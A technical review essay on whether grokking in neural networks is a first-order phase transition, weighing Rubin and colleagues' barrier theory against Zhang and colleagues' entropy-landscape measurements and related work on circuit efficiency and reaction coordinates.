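Its slope is 1 − 2UΦ + γΦ². At Φ = 0 the slope is 1 whatever the value of U, so zero is always a minimum (Φ cannot be negative). The slope reaches zero elsewhere only if U is at least √γ, and at that value a second minimum appears. The minima are level when the second one also has an action of zero, which means that 1 − UΦ + (γ/3)Φ² must touch zero without crossing it. That happens when U² = 4γ/3, so U = √(4γ/3), and the second minimum is then at Φ = √(3/γ). Between the two minima the action rises to a top one third of the way along, at a height of

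(4/27) √(3/γ) × P.

Rubin and colleagues set γ = 0.0001. The outer minimum is then at Φ ≈ 173, the top of the barrier is at Φ ≈ 58, and the barrier height is 25.7P, or about 10,290 nats for P = 401. Unequal amplitudes do not lower the barrier, because the only saddle point between the two minima lies on the line Φ = Ψ. The true barrier in these equations is twice as high, about 20,600 nats, because the weights are real numbers. This forces the amplitudes at k and −k to be equal, so a neuron has to raise both together.

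This number depends heavily on the penalty. The height is proportional to 1/√γ, so setting γ = 1 would reduce it from 10,290 nats to about 103. That would still be far too high to cross, but the hundredfold difference comes from a constant that Rubin and colleagues introduced for convenience.

### Where the mixed phase begins and ends

The same algebra predicts the noise level at which the two minima are equally deep. Before the transition, a is very close to −1, so U equals u. With the paper's settings (σ_a² = 0.002/N), the second minimum appears at σ² ≈ 0.254 and becomes as deep as the first at σ² ≈ 0.236.

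Rubin and colleagues put the start of the mixed phase at about 0.227, roughly 4% below 0.236. Part of the gap may come from their definition. They use the point where the minima in their numerical solution differ by on the order of one nat, and do not solve for the point where the minima are equal. By their own equations, though, the outer minimum would already hold about 15% of the probability at 0.227, so 0.236 seems the better figure for the onset.

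In their solution, the mixed phase lasts from σ² = 0.227 to 0.175, while a goes from −1 to −0.7. They describe this 30% fall in the error over a small range of noise as a manifestation of grokking. The same feedback as in the teacher–student model keeps the product U = ua² almost exactly at the value where the minima are equally deep, so the barrier stays close to 25.7P throughout the phase. Equal depth also requires |a| = σ²/0.236, which gives 0.74 at the end of the phase, reasonably close to the paper's 0.7.

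The paper's value for the end of the mixed phase is less certain than its value for the onset. To calculate how much the specialised neurons reduce the error, the appendix uses a formula for the kernel's response to the target that lacks a factor of 4P², about 640,000. The appendix's derivation of the action contains this factor, and its kernel for the infinitely wide network also requires it. The omission does not affect the barrier or the onset, because a is close to −1 there with or without the factor. With the factor restored, only about one neuron in 600,000 would need to specialise in a given frequency to bring a to −0.74, and the mixed phase would not end at 0.175.

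A network of 1,000 neurons cannot have one specialised neuron in every 600,000. The theory also assumes that each neuron has only a small effect on the error, but at these settings a single specialised neuron would have an enormous effect. Much larger networks, scaled as the paper prescribes, would satisfy the assumption. The figure of 10,290 nats therefore follows from the published equations but is not a reliable prediction for a real network with P = 401 and N = 1,000.

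The independence of the frequencies causes another mismatch. In this action each frequency has its own double well, so one neuron may carry many frequencies, and in the last phase it would carry all 200. Gromov's solution has one frequency per neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that every neuron uses a single frequency in a sufficiently wide quadratic network that maximises the margin (the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong answer). Rubin and colleagues say that their outer minima correspond to Gromov's cosines. This holds for a neuron with one raised frequency, but the simplified penalty does not stop it from raising others.

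### What the heights imply for the delay

Under the escape-time rule, a barrier of 1.5 nats lengthens the wait about 4.5 times, though the rule is meant for high barriers and there is hardly any wait at this height. A barrier of 10,290 nats multiplies the time by a number with more than 4,000 digits, so no training run would ever cross it. Both transitions are first-order by the same definition, so we can infer almost nothing about the delay from that label alone. A delay of 100,000 to a million steps needs a barrier in a fairly narrow range, about 11 to 14 nats if the factor C is around one step, and neither model is near that range at the published settings.

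Gromov's network grokked without added noise or weight decay. He started from random, normally distributed weights and trained on 49% of the table by plain gradient descent, and test accuracy rose late and suddenly. Without noise, such a run cannot climb a barrier. It also would not meet this one, because the initial rise in the action comes from weight decay. His runs don't refute the equilibrium theory, since their conditions are different. Rubin and colleagues cite a match with his results, but that match is between the final weights and is not evidence that a barrier delayed grokking in his networks.

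Both heights also describe a single neuron while the rest of the network is at equilibrium. A real network has many neurons that could cross the barrier, and if N of them can cross independently, the first crossing comes about N times sooner. For N = 700, this is equivalent to lowering the barrier by 6.6 nats. This reduction makes no difference in the modular model, but in the teacher–student model some neuron would be crossing almost all the time, and the network's output would change gradually as the specialised fraction grew.

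The shape of the action also depends on the other neurons through the remaining error, which has not yet reached its equilibrium value during training. A teacher–student network starts with b = 1. If the formula applies at that point, Φ = 0 is not a minimum, and neurons move towards the teacher's direction without meeting a barrier. With u = 30.2 and c = −0.3, two separate wells exist only while b is between about 0.287 and 0.323. Some neurons could have moved outwards before the barrier formed.

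The modular model has no such early route. Training starts with *a* close to −1, the same value as at the transition, so the full barrier is present from the first step. With normally distributed starting weights, Φ is typically about 1/P, or 0.0025, while the top of the barrier is at Φ = 58. If the equations held at these settings, noisy training from an ordinary start would never reach the equilibrium they describe.

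## Does their transition explain delayed generalisation?

A barrier can account for grokking only if the network has already fitted its training examples before crossing it. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the network has not learned part of the target before the transition, and its error is as large on the training examples as on new ones. Their evidence connecting the transition with delayed generalisation comes from separate runs on a small dataset, described in an appendix.

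### Dataset size and training time

Rubin and colleagues give a brief reason for treating grokking as an equilibrium effect. Test performance can also improve abruptly as the number of training examples grows, and networks often respond similarly to more training time and more data. Their example is one-pass training, where every step uses fresh examples, so plotting performance against training time is nearly the same as plotting it against dataset size.

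A grokking network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, so training for longer adds no new data. Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, call grokking a "uniquely offline property" of repeated training on one dataset. In one-pass training, every example is new to the network, so there is no gap between training and test error that could close late. The analogy between time and data is therefore weakest where grokking occurs.

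Bordelon and colleagues also show that a theory can describe the delay itself. Without assuming anything about weight decay, they derived how training and test loss change over time in a simple model and obtained a formula for the gap between them. The gap depends on how well the network's initial features suit the task and how slowly those features change.

### What averaging over the data removes

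The continuum approximation averages over all possible inputs, so training error and test error are equal in the theory. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking", but argue that it preserves the underlying feature learning. According to *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, delayed generalisation requires a dataset large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training loss tracks test loss throughout. The continuum approximation rules out this condition.

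The approximation also makes memorising impossible. It takes n to infinity with n/σ² fixed, so the allowed error σ² grows with the data and no single label has much influence. The main experiment is finite, but its settings also allow little memorising. For a network with 3,000 examples, σ² = 0.18 and the fixed kernel of the infinite-width limit, the standard regression formula implies that changing one training label by 1 moves the output on that example by only about 0.015. If the network had memorised its labels, the output would move by nearly 1.

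At the predicted threshold, the networks in the main experiment have learned about 70% of the linear part of the target and almost none of the cubic part. By the theory's figures, about 40% of the variance in the training labels is still unexplained at that point, whereas a grokking network has a training error near zero before its test error falls. The modular-addition calculation is further from grokking, because at its transition the network has learned none of the table. Rubin and colleagues write that the flat stretch and sudden fall of its error "can also be understood as Grokking", but no cells were held out, so the curve shows training error, and any network that is slow to start learning would produce the same shape.

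Both calculations thus describe a network that begins to learn, whereas grokking is a change from one way of fitting the training data to another. The order parameters in these models could not easily show that change, because a neuron that helps to memorise examples and a neuron that has learned nothing would both have little overlap with the teacher. Both would sit in the minimum at Φ = 0.

### Claims that the paper does not make

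Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's paper has no memorising minimum, reports no hysteresis experiment and never uses the word "hysteresis". Some later descriptions nonetheless attribute a memorising state to it. For example, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived two competing minima, one for memorisation and one for generalisation, and demonstrated hysteresis.

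Rubin and colleagues never use the phrase "entropy barrier". They describe a free-energy barrier and don't divide it into energy and entropy. The claim that grokking needs an entropy barrier is an inference by other authors. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* attributes an entropy barrier to the theory, and Zhang and colleagues present the absence of such a barrier as a challenge to the theory.

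### The runs with 600 examples

Rubin and colleagues anticipated the objection about averaged data. In their Appendix D, they trained teacher–student networks on only n = 600 examples, with d = 150 as before, noise σ² = 0.05 and ε = −1.2. Making ε larger in magnitude raised the cubic part's share of the target's variance from 35% to about 90%. They trained 50 networks for 7 million epochs at each of three widths, N = 2,800, 1,400 and 700.

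They varied the width rather than the noise because very low noise would have brought the networks back to the averaged-data limit, and very high noise would have stopped them from learning even the training set, which would have hidden any gap. Narrowing the network strengthens feature learning. With the other settings fixed, the effective interaction u is about 3.8 at N = 2,800, 7.5 at N = 1,400 and 15.1 at N = 700. These values are all below the threshold of 30.2 for ε = −0.3, but a stronger cubic part lowers that threshold.

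A simple estimate shows why a gap between training and test error can open here. Early in training, the pull on a neuron's weights is roughly along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Part of this sum points in the teacher's direction, and the rest comes from chance correlations between the labels and the other 149 directions. Moving along the chance part lowers the training error but not the test error. The chance part is about 0.28 times as large as the teacher part in the main experiment, but about 1.5 times as large with 600 examples and ε = −1.2.

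Three results support the proposed link with grokking:

- At N = 2,800 the measured action of the neurons had a single minimum. Two more minima appeared at N = 1,400 and became more pronounced at N = 700.
- At N = 700 the test loss fell sharply late in training, after a long period in which it had stayed level or risen slightly.
- The narrower networks went on learning the cubic part on test data while their progress on training data levelled off.

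Specialised neurons and late generalisation occur together in a network with a real training set. The averaged theory, solved for these settings, also predicts the transition between N = 2,800 and N = 1,400. That agreement may be partly luck, because the theory leaves out the accidental correlations, which are large here.

The runs don't establish that the networks were waiting at a barrier. If they were, their escape times should be widely spread, with two or three of the 50 networks taking more than three times the average. If they were drifting down similar slopes instead, they would change at closer times. If neurons cross the barrier one by one, the same comparison applies to individual neurons. Rubin and colleagues plotted every network's loss but did not report the distribution of escape times.

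They also did not test for hysteresis, which is difficult when the control parameter is network width. An experimenter can raise and lower the noise or the number of examples during a run, but changing a network's width from 2,800 to 700 and back means removing neurons and then adding them again. The input dimension stayed at 150 throughout, so the runs cannot show whether a barrier grows with the size of the system.

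Rubin and colleagues argue in their main discussion that grokking "is a result of a first order phase transition". In the appendix, they say that the runs support their "conjecture" that such transitions are a potential mechanism. The evidence fits the more cautious wording in the appendix better.

### Ungrokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a theory in which memorising is a state in its own right. They suppose that a network contains two mechanisms, or "circuits", that both answer the training examples correctly, one by memorising and the other by generalising. Weight decay favours whichever circuit produces confident answers from smaller weights. As examples are added, the memorising circuit needs larger weights to stay equally confident, but the generalising circuit does not. Weight decay therefore favours memorising below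 some critical dataset size and generalising above it.

Varma and colleagues' theory predicts that a network can lose the ability to generalise. To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113 until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small part of the table. When that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they named "ungrokking". Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected the dataset size at which this happened, as the theory had also predicted. The final state of a trained network therefore depends on the amount of data, even if the network has already found the general solution.

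The graph of final accuracy against dataset size resembles a physicist's phase diagram much more than an ordinary grokking curve does. Varma and colleagues call the steep fall in it a phase transition, but they did not test whether it is a jump. At intermediate sizes some networks settled at middling accuracy, and among runs with similar total weight, accuracy varied smoothly with dataset size. The ratio between the two circuits' outputs changed by six orders of magnitude across the sizes studied. Accuracy mostly depends on which output is larger, so a gradual change in this ratio is enough to make the accuracy curve steep. The researchers also kept the modulus at 113, so we cannot tell from their data whether the curve sharpens as the problem grows.

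A simplified model in the same paper shows how either kind of change could arise. Each circuit has a strength w, and the training loss depends only on the sum of the two strengths. The weight-decay cost of a circuit is proportional to P²w^(2/κ), where P is larger for a less efficient circuit and κ plays the role of the number of layers. At the critical dataset size both circuits have the same P. Splitting a fixed total strength equally between them then costs

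2^(1 − 2/κ)

times as much as giving it all to one.

For κ = 3, the split has 1.26 times the weight-decay penalty of a pure state. The two pure states are then separate minima with a barrier between them, and the state with the lowest penalty switches abruptly from memorising to generalising. For κ = 1, the split has half the penalty of a pure state, so a mixture is best and its proportions shift smoothly with the amount of data. The behaviour changes at κ = 2. The efficiency theory therefore allows a first-order change between memorising and generalising but doesn't require one.

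### Semi-grokking and the starting point

Varma and colleagues tested which case occurs in practice by training networks from random weights near the critical dataset size, 10 at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. In at least 6 of the 200 networks, test accuracy rose late but ended at a middling level, which they call "semi-grokking". Many others paused on the way up. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%.

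Stable mixtures would favour a smooth transition, but Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more time. Intermediate accuracy is also compatible with a first-order transition, because a network's output changes gradually in the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe.

Together, the two experiments show something similar to hysteresis, although they were not designed to detect it, since no network went down in dataset size and then back up. Starting from random weights, a network reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked still had about 70% after retraining on only 800–1,000. Between those sizes, the outcome depended on where training started. In the ungrokking runs, networks that started from the general solution also ended with lower training loss than networks that started from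 random weights, so the randomly initialised networks had not found the best available state.

A metastable memorising state would produce this pattern, but so would a slow search without a barrier. The time needed to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so a randomly initialised network may need longer training than anyone has tried. Varma and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a single critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept" because initialisation and training affect which circuits a network finds.

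*When Data Falls Short* (2025), a study of training below the critical size, still explains both effects by circuit efficiency. Generalisation can also disappear when the dataset is unchanged. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", a late fall in test accuracy in networks trained without weight decay. With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly and then remained stable for a long time. A loss of generalisation therefore doesn't by itself identify a transition driven by dataset size.

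*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses weight decay as the control parameter and fits the time to grok with a power law around a critical value of about 0.016. If grokking required escape over a barrier, the wait would grow exponentially with the barrier's height, so a power law hints at a different mechanism. But if the height varied with weight decay, the wait could still look like a power law over a limited range. Direct evidence of hysteresis so far comes from linear networks that researchers deliberately started in the wrong phase.

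## How did Zhang and colleagues look for an entropy barrier, and what did they find?

Rubin and colleagues calculated a barrier from a theory of single neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure one in a transformer that groks by estimating how much of its parameter space lies at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. An entropy barrier would appear as a band of low entropy between the memorising and generalising states. They took the method from their group's earlier study, which examined generalisation in ordinary networks rather than grokking.

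### The high-entropy advantage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, treated a network's weights as the coordinates of atoms and its training loss as their potential energy. They then asked how well a typical network with a given training loss generalises. Ordinary training can't be used to measure this, because an optimiser may favour atypical solutions.

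One of their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made the task harder by using only 250 images for training and 250 for testing, with a small convolutional network of 362 parameters. They trained the network 200 times by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the downhill direction from a few examples at a time. At a training loss of about 0.04, the trained networks classified about 68% of the test images correctly, while the accuracy with the highest entropy was about 76%. Yang and colleagues call this gap the high-entropy advantage.

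Zhang and colleagues compared high-entropy networks with trained ones on four kinds of task (a synthetic spiral, house prices, digits and polymer properties). The high-entropy networks generally did better than the trained ones or about as well. Their advantage was larger in narrower networks. On one spiral task, it shrank as the network's width rose from 30 neurons and disappeared at 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network encoding a simple rule needs fewer of its neurons, so the others can vary freely. In a space with many dimensions, even a small increase in each weight's range can greatly increase the volume. If 1,000 weights can each range over an interval twice as wide, the volume is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger and the entropy is 693 nats higher. The explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the measured volumes that they did not test separately.

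Zhang and colleagues tested the volumes by simulating the MNIST network as a physical system at a low fixed temperature, with no special sampling, and averaging four runs. Test accuracy climbed slowly towards 76%, as it should if 76% is the equilibrium value. The training loss was also falling, which could have explained the improvement, but accuracy still rose with time when they looked only at moments with a loss between 0.040 and 0.041.

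### Wang–Landau molecular dynamics

In principle, one could measure the volumes by choosing weights at random and counting how many choices land at each loss and accuracy. But nearly all of these networks would perform at chance. A region with entropy 50 nats below that of the most common one would turn up about once in 5 × 10²¹ tries.

Wang–Landau molecular dynamics (WLMD) gets round this with a running estimate of the entropy, which it uses to drive the network away from values it has already visited. Zhang and colleagues divide the map of log training loss and test accuracy into rectangular bins, and start with an estimate of zero everywhere. The sampler then repeats four steps:

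1. Compute the network's training loss and test accuracy, which give its position on the map.
2. Raise the entropy estimate slightly at that position, with a narrow bump that spills over into neighbouring bins.
3. Push the weights in the direction that lowers the estimate.
4. Move the weights, adding friction and random kicks that hold their speeds at a fixed temperature.

In step 3, the acceleration of a weight c is

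−(∂S/∂ℓ)(∂ℓ/∂c) − (∂S/∂A)(∂A/∂c),

where S is the running estimate, ℓ is the logarithm of the training loss and A is the test accuracy. The first factor in each product is the slope of the estimate on the map, which comes from comparing adjacent bins. The second is an ordinary gradient, of the kind used in training. Where the estimate is higher at high loss, the first product moves the weights downhill on the loss, just as training does. Once the estimate has piled up at low loss, the same product moves them uphill.

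The running estimate acts as a potential energy, so at temperature 1 the time the network spends in a bin is proportional to the bin's volume times exp(−estimate), which equals exp(true entropy − estimate). If the estimate for a bin is too low relative to the others, the network visits that bin more often and the estimate rises. The corrections balance only when the estimate matches the true entropy up to a constant, after which the network visits all bins equally. The constant remains unknown, so only differences in entropy between bins are meaningful.

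### A three-bin example

Suppose the map has only three bins, for memorising, intermediate and generalising networks, with volumes of 1, 10 and 100. Their true entropies are 0, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. For simplicity, suppose also that the sampler always goes to the bin whose true entropy exceeds its estimate by the most, though the real sampler moves at random and only tends to go there. Each visit adds 1 nat to that bin's estimate.

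The first three visits go to the generalising bin, whose excess falls from 4.61 to 1.61. The intermediate bin now has the largest excess, 2.30, so it gets the fourth visit. The two bins then alternate through the eighth visit, and the ninth goes to the memorising bin. The sampler then switches to steps of 0.1 nats and makes twelve more visits.

| Bin | True entropy | Estimate after 9 visits | Estimate after 12 more | Final estimate relative to memorising |
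|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 2.30 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Generalising | 4.61 | 5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

After nine visits, the estimated difference between the outer bins is 4 nats, which is 0.6 too low. The smaller steps remove almost all of that error.

In this example, entropy rises all the way from memorising to generalising, so there is no entropy barrier. If the volumes were 10, 1 and 100, the same procedure would converge to entropies of 2.3, 0 and 4.6 nats, and the middle dip would be an entropy barrier of 2.3 nats for a network that starts by memorising.

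### Making the sampler work on a network

The sampler needs large updates early to fill in large differences quickly, and small ones later to avoid adding noise. Zhang and colleagues increase the update size steadily to a maximum and then shrink it in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the start. This schedule keeps some ability to correct mistakes late in the run, because the 1/t updates between 10 and 100 million steps add up to as much as those between 1 and 10 million.

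Test accuracy causes a difficulty because it has no useful gradient. It changes in steps, when the network gets one more test example right or wrong, and stays constant in between. The sampler therefore uses a smoothed accuracy. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, each test example contributes

1/(1 + exp(−5δ)),

where δ is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. An example that the network gets right by a margin of 1 contributes 0.993, one it gets right by 0.1 contributes 0.62, and one it gets wrong by 1 contributes 0.007. In their experiments the smoothed accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the true one, except in the first 10 million steps, when the difference was as large as 30%. They argue that early errors do no lasting harm, because the sampler can recover from a wrong estimate.

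The gradient of the smoothed accuracy depends on the test answers, so WLMD is a way to measure volumes, not a fair way to train. We can't infer from how fast it finds generalising networks how fast an optimiser without those answers would find them.

Most of the parameter space has a high training loss, and sampling it would waste computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an artificial entropy of β(L − L₀)² whenever the loss L is above a chosen threshold L₀, which pushes the network back towards low loss. This term is zero below the threshold, so it does not distort the low-loss region they are studying.

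The volumes would also be infinite if weights could take any value, so the main experiments keep each weight between −3/√m and 3/√m, where m is the number of neurons in the layer. For 128 neurons, the limits are about ±0.27. A weight that reaches a limit bounces back. Yang and colleagues used ±2/√m and found that other reasonable limits did not change their results qualitatively, although none of their tasks involved grokking.

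### The three arithmetic tasks

For the grokking experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, with width 128, four attention heads and a further layer of 512 neurons. These dimensions imply a little over 200,000 weights, around 600 times as many as the MNIST network they used to check the sampler. To save computation, they reduced the modulus from 113 to 67, which gives a table of 4,489 cells, and they trained on a random half of the cells.

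Zhang and colleagues trained the network on three operations of increasing difficulty, for 10,000 steps each. They used AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay.

| Operation (modulo 67) | Result of training |
|---|---|
| x + y | groks |
| x² + y | groks, with a longer delay |
| x³ + xy² + y | does not generalise |

Zhang and colleagues ran eight copies of the sampler in parallel from different random seeds and averaged their entropy estimates every 100,000 epochs. A million epochs took about a day on four consumer graphics cards, or roughly 100 GPU-hours. They report that convergence usually takes tens to hundreds of millions of epochs, or thousands to tens of thousands of GPU-hours at that rate.

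### No dip between memorising and generalising

The resulting entropy landscape has log training loss on the horizontal axis and test accuracy on the vertical axis. Among networks with the same training loss, entropy peaks at the accuracy shared by the largest volume of networks. Zhang and colleagues join these peaks into an equilibrium curve, which gives the accuracy one would expect at each training loss if the network had time to explore all the weights available to it.

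For the two operations that grok, the AdamW path across the map is roughly L-shaped. The network first moves left along the bottom as training loss falls and test accuracy stays low. It then moves up the left-hand side as test accuracy improves at low training loss. Grokking happens on this vertical stretch, and Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier along it.

The equilibrium curve lies far above the bottom of the L, which is stronger evidence against a barrier than a flat stretch would be. At low loss, memorising networks occupy a small volume, and larger volumes lie at higher accuracies with no dip in between. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorising is neither an equilibrium state nor a metastable one. The network still takes a long time to leave it, which they attribute to slow, glass-like dynamics.

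They also found that at low training loss, equilibrium accuracy improves continuously as the loss falls, with no jump from memorising to generalising. Generalisation is worse for x² + y than for x + y, both at equilibrium and along the training path.

On the third operation, even the equilibrium networks fail to generalise, although the sampler found some networks with a test accuracy of about 20%, compared with 1.5% for guessing. This result serves as a control. It shows that the method doesn't find good generalisation at high entropy for every task, so whether a generalising solution takes up a large volume depends on the task.

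Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between the AdamW path and the equilibrium curve as much larger than the high-entropy advantage in Yang and colleagues' earlier study. The two results are not fully comparable, because Yang and colleagues mostly used SGD, which they chose because it often generalises better than other optimisers, and they tuned its settings. Some of the difference could therefore come from the optimiser. Still, a network that has grokked eventually closes most of the gap by itself, so we would expect a large gap before grokking if the network was far from equilibrium.

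### The landscape at a fixed weight norm

If grokking is a slow return to equilibrium, a network that doesn't grok should stay close to the equilibrium curve throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested this by holding the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at 30. Liu and colleagues had earlier argued that grokking disappears when the norm is kept in a suitable range. For comparison, random weights within the limits of the main experiment would have a norm of roughly 60 to 70.

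They trained transformers with widths of 32, 64 and 128 on x + y, with no weight decay. All three generalised after almost the same number of steps and without the usual delay. The AdamW path ran just below the equilibrium curve, so the high-entropy advantage was much smaller, though still present. The advantage had no clear relationship to the network's width, unlike in the earlier study.

This fits the prediction, but fixing the norm changes both the path the optimiser takes and which networks the sampler counts. With the norm fixed, the sampler did not reach any severely memorising networks. The gap may therefore shrink partly because the states at the bottom of the original map are no longer available. Without those states, these runs also cannot show whether there is a barrier between memorising and generalising, so the evidence against a barrier comes only from the landscapes in which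 the norm was free to vary.

### The case against a first-order transition

Zhang and colleagues draw two arguments from the landscapes. The first is about the barrier:

1. If grokking is a first-order transition, the network must cross a free-energy barrier between memorising and generalising.
2. Such a barrier requires a rise in energy or a fall in entropy.
3. The energy is the training loss, which does not have to rise as the network goes from memorising to generalising.
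4. Entropy does not fall along that route either.
5. There is therefore no free-energy barrier, and grokking is not a first-order transition.

The second argument is about equilibrium:

1. At a first-order transition, the equilibrium value of the order parameter jumps.
2. Test accuracy is a natural order parameter for grokking, because it changes greatly when a network groks.
3. The equilibrium curve gives test accuracy as a function of training loss, and it has no jump at low loss.
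4. Grokking is therefore not a first-order transition.

The absence of a barrier does not by itself rule out a first-order transition. In the double well described earlier, the minimum at m = 0 disappears once r falls below 0. A system that starts there then has no barrier to cross, even though the equilibrium value still jumps at r = 1. Ruling out a transition whose barrier has already vanished therefore also requires a continuous equilibrium curve.

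The second argument is more demanding because it uses the highest point in each slice rather than the average. Suppose the slices had two peaks, at 5% and 95% accuracy, and the second overtook the first as the loss fell. The highest point would jump from 5% to 95%, even in a finite network, while the average would move smoothly between them and could hide the switch. Yang and colleagues plotted the average in their smallest experiment. Zhang and colleagues define equilibrium by the maximum, so a real jump should appear on their curve if the sampler has converged, the bins are fine enough and test accuracy separates the phases.

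Both arguments depend on whether training loss and test accuracy can reveal a barrier. Test accuracy is the share of test examples the network answers correctly, and it does not measure the network's internal structure.

### Why the two papers disagree

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "overturn" the conclusion of Rubin and colleagues. They suggest that differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement, and point out that their own setting is closer to the one in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. The settings do differ in that a transformer trained on half of an addition table can fit the training cells in many ways without learning the rule, whereas the main calculations of Rubin and colleagues leave almost no room for memorising.

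The two groups also measured different things, and this may matter more than the difference in architecture. Zhang and colleagues describe the two minima of the earlier theory as a memorising state and a generalising state of the network. In that theory, however, the minima belong to a single neuron, and test accuracy need not jump when individual neurons do. A continuous equilibrium curve would be evidence against a transition of the whole network, but even if both groups had studied the same network, it would not by itself refute the transition that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived.

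Zhang and colleagues write in their list of contributions that grokking is "NOT" a first-order phase transition, but in the closing discussion they write only that the equilibrium accuracy "appears continuous", which "strongly suggests" the same conclusion. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the landscapes have a finite resolution and come from one modulus. The fixed-norm runs did vary the network's width, but only under conditions that removed grokking.

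Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the original kind of grokking task and that others need to check whether the findings hold elsewhere. They leave open whether a grokking network is strictly a glass, which would require quantitative measurements of its structure and motion. They also leave open how glassy behaviour affects the methods that remove grokking. They published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Searches for the conference's reviews found none, and no reply from Rubin, Seroussi or Ringel is known.

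## Can the choice of coordinates, weighting and region hide a barrier?

In principle, yes. Networks that share a position on an entropy landscape may otherwise have little in common. The measured volume also depends on which settings of the weights the researchers include and how much each one counts. Rubin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues made different choices on all these points:

| | Rubin and colleagues (experiments) | Zhang and colleagues |
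|---|---|---|
| Network | two layers, 700 hidden neurons at the base size | one-layer transformer, over 200,000 weights |
| Task | cubic function of one direction in the input | three operations modulo 67, half of each table for training |
| Order parameter | one neuron's overlap with the teacher | test accuracy of the whole network |
| Weighting of states | Gaussian prior from weight decay, times the fit to the data | uniform within bounds, or uniform at norm 30 |
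| Control variable | noise, or width in the runs with 600 examples | training loss |
| Sizes tested | four, with input dimension from about 53 to 212 | one modulus; three widths, but only at norm 30 |

The differences in order parameter, weighting and control variable alone could have led the two groups to opposite answers.

### A barrier that the landscape cannot show

Neither paper discusses how a landscape might hide a barrier, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose that all the networks with a certain low training loss fall into four groups:

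| Group | Test accuracy | Volume | Connected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | low | e⁰ | the neck |
| Neck | half | e⁻²⁰ | memorising and generalising |
| Dead end | half | e¹⁰ | neither |
| Generalising | high | e³⁰ | the neck |

A network that memorises can generalise without raising its loss only by passing through the neck. The neck's volume is e²⁰ times smaller than that of the memorising group, which makes the wait about 485 million times longer. The landscape adds together the volumes of all networks with the same accuracy. At half accuracy the total is e¹⁰ + e⁻²⁰, where the second term is the neck's and makes up about one part in ten trillion. The entropies for low, half and high accuracy are 0, 10 and 30 nats, so the landscape rises all the way and seems to have no barrier.

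The landscape would look the same whether the dead end was completely isolated or connected to the generalising networks but not to the memorising ones. In the second case, its networks could be damaged versions of generalising networks.

A dip in the landscape, where very few networks have some intermediate accuracy, is more informative than the absence of one. A network's accuracy changes in small steps, so it has to pass through the dip on its way from 1% to 99%, which makes the dip a real bottleneck. Finding many networks at every intermediate accuracy doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because those networks may not be on the route from memorising to generalising.

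Researchers who simulate crystals and proteins have long dealt with this problem. The review *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) illustrates it with free-energy maps in two coordinates, q and q′. In one map, a system that seems to be at the top of the barrier along q still has to cross a second barrier along q′, which a graph against q alone would not show. *Optimal reaction coordinates and kinetic rates from the projected dynamics* (2023) distinguishes calculating the free energy accurately along a given coordinate from finding the right coordinate. The first requires enough sampling, but more sampling along the wrong coordinate doesn't help with the second.

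In further experiments, Zhang and colleagues used test loss instead of accuracy and again found no entropy barrier, only a single connected region of high entropy. Their result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the accuracy scale. But test loss and test accuracy both measure a network's answers rather than how it computes them, so both could hide the same neck.

### How to test a coordinate

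The ideal coordinate for a rare transition is the committor, the probability that a system starting from a given configuration reaches the new state before returning to the old one. For grokking, this would be the probability that a network trained further with a little noise generalises before it goes back to memorising.

*Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) points out that, along almost any single coordinate, some configurations of the old state look like configurations of the new one. Test accuracy avoids this problem because it separates memorising networks from generalising ones by definition. But it may still be a poor measure of how far a network has moved from memorising to generalising.

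*Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) describes how to check a coordinate. Researchers collect many configurations with the same value of the coordinate and estimate the committor of each. If the coordinate is good, the estimates cluster tightly around one value. A wide spread, or several clusters, indicates that the coordinate leaves out something important.

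Neither group has reported such a test for grokking, but it looks feasible. One could take 50 transformers with the same low training loss and 50% test accuracy, some from the middle of ordinary grokking runs and some from the sampler, and continue training each one 20 times with different noise. Zhang and colleagues report that AdamW needs about 72 seconds per 1,000 steps on one graphics card, so 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps would take about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 for their x + y landscape. If the networks from grokking runs usually went on to generalise and the sampled ones stayed near 50%, test accuracy would be a poor coordinate. If all 50 behaved alike, a hidden neck would be much less plausible.

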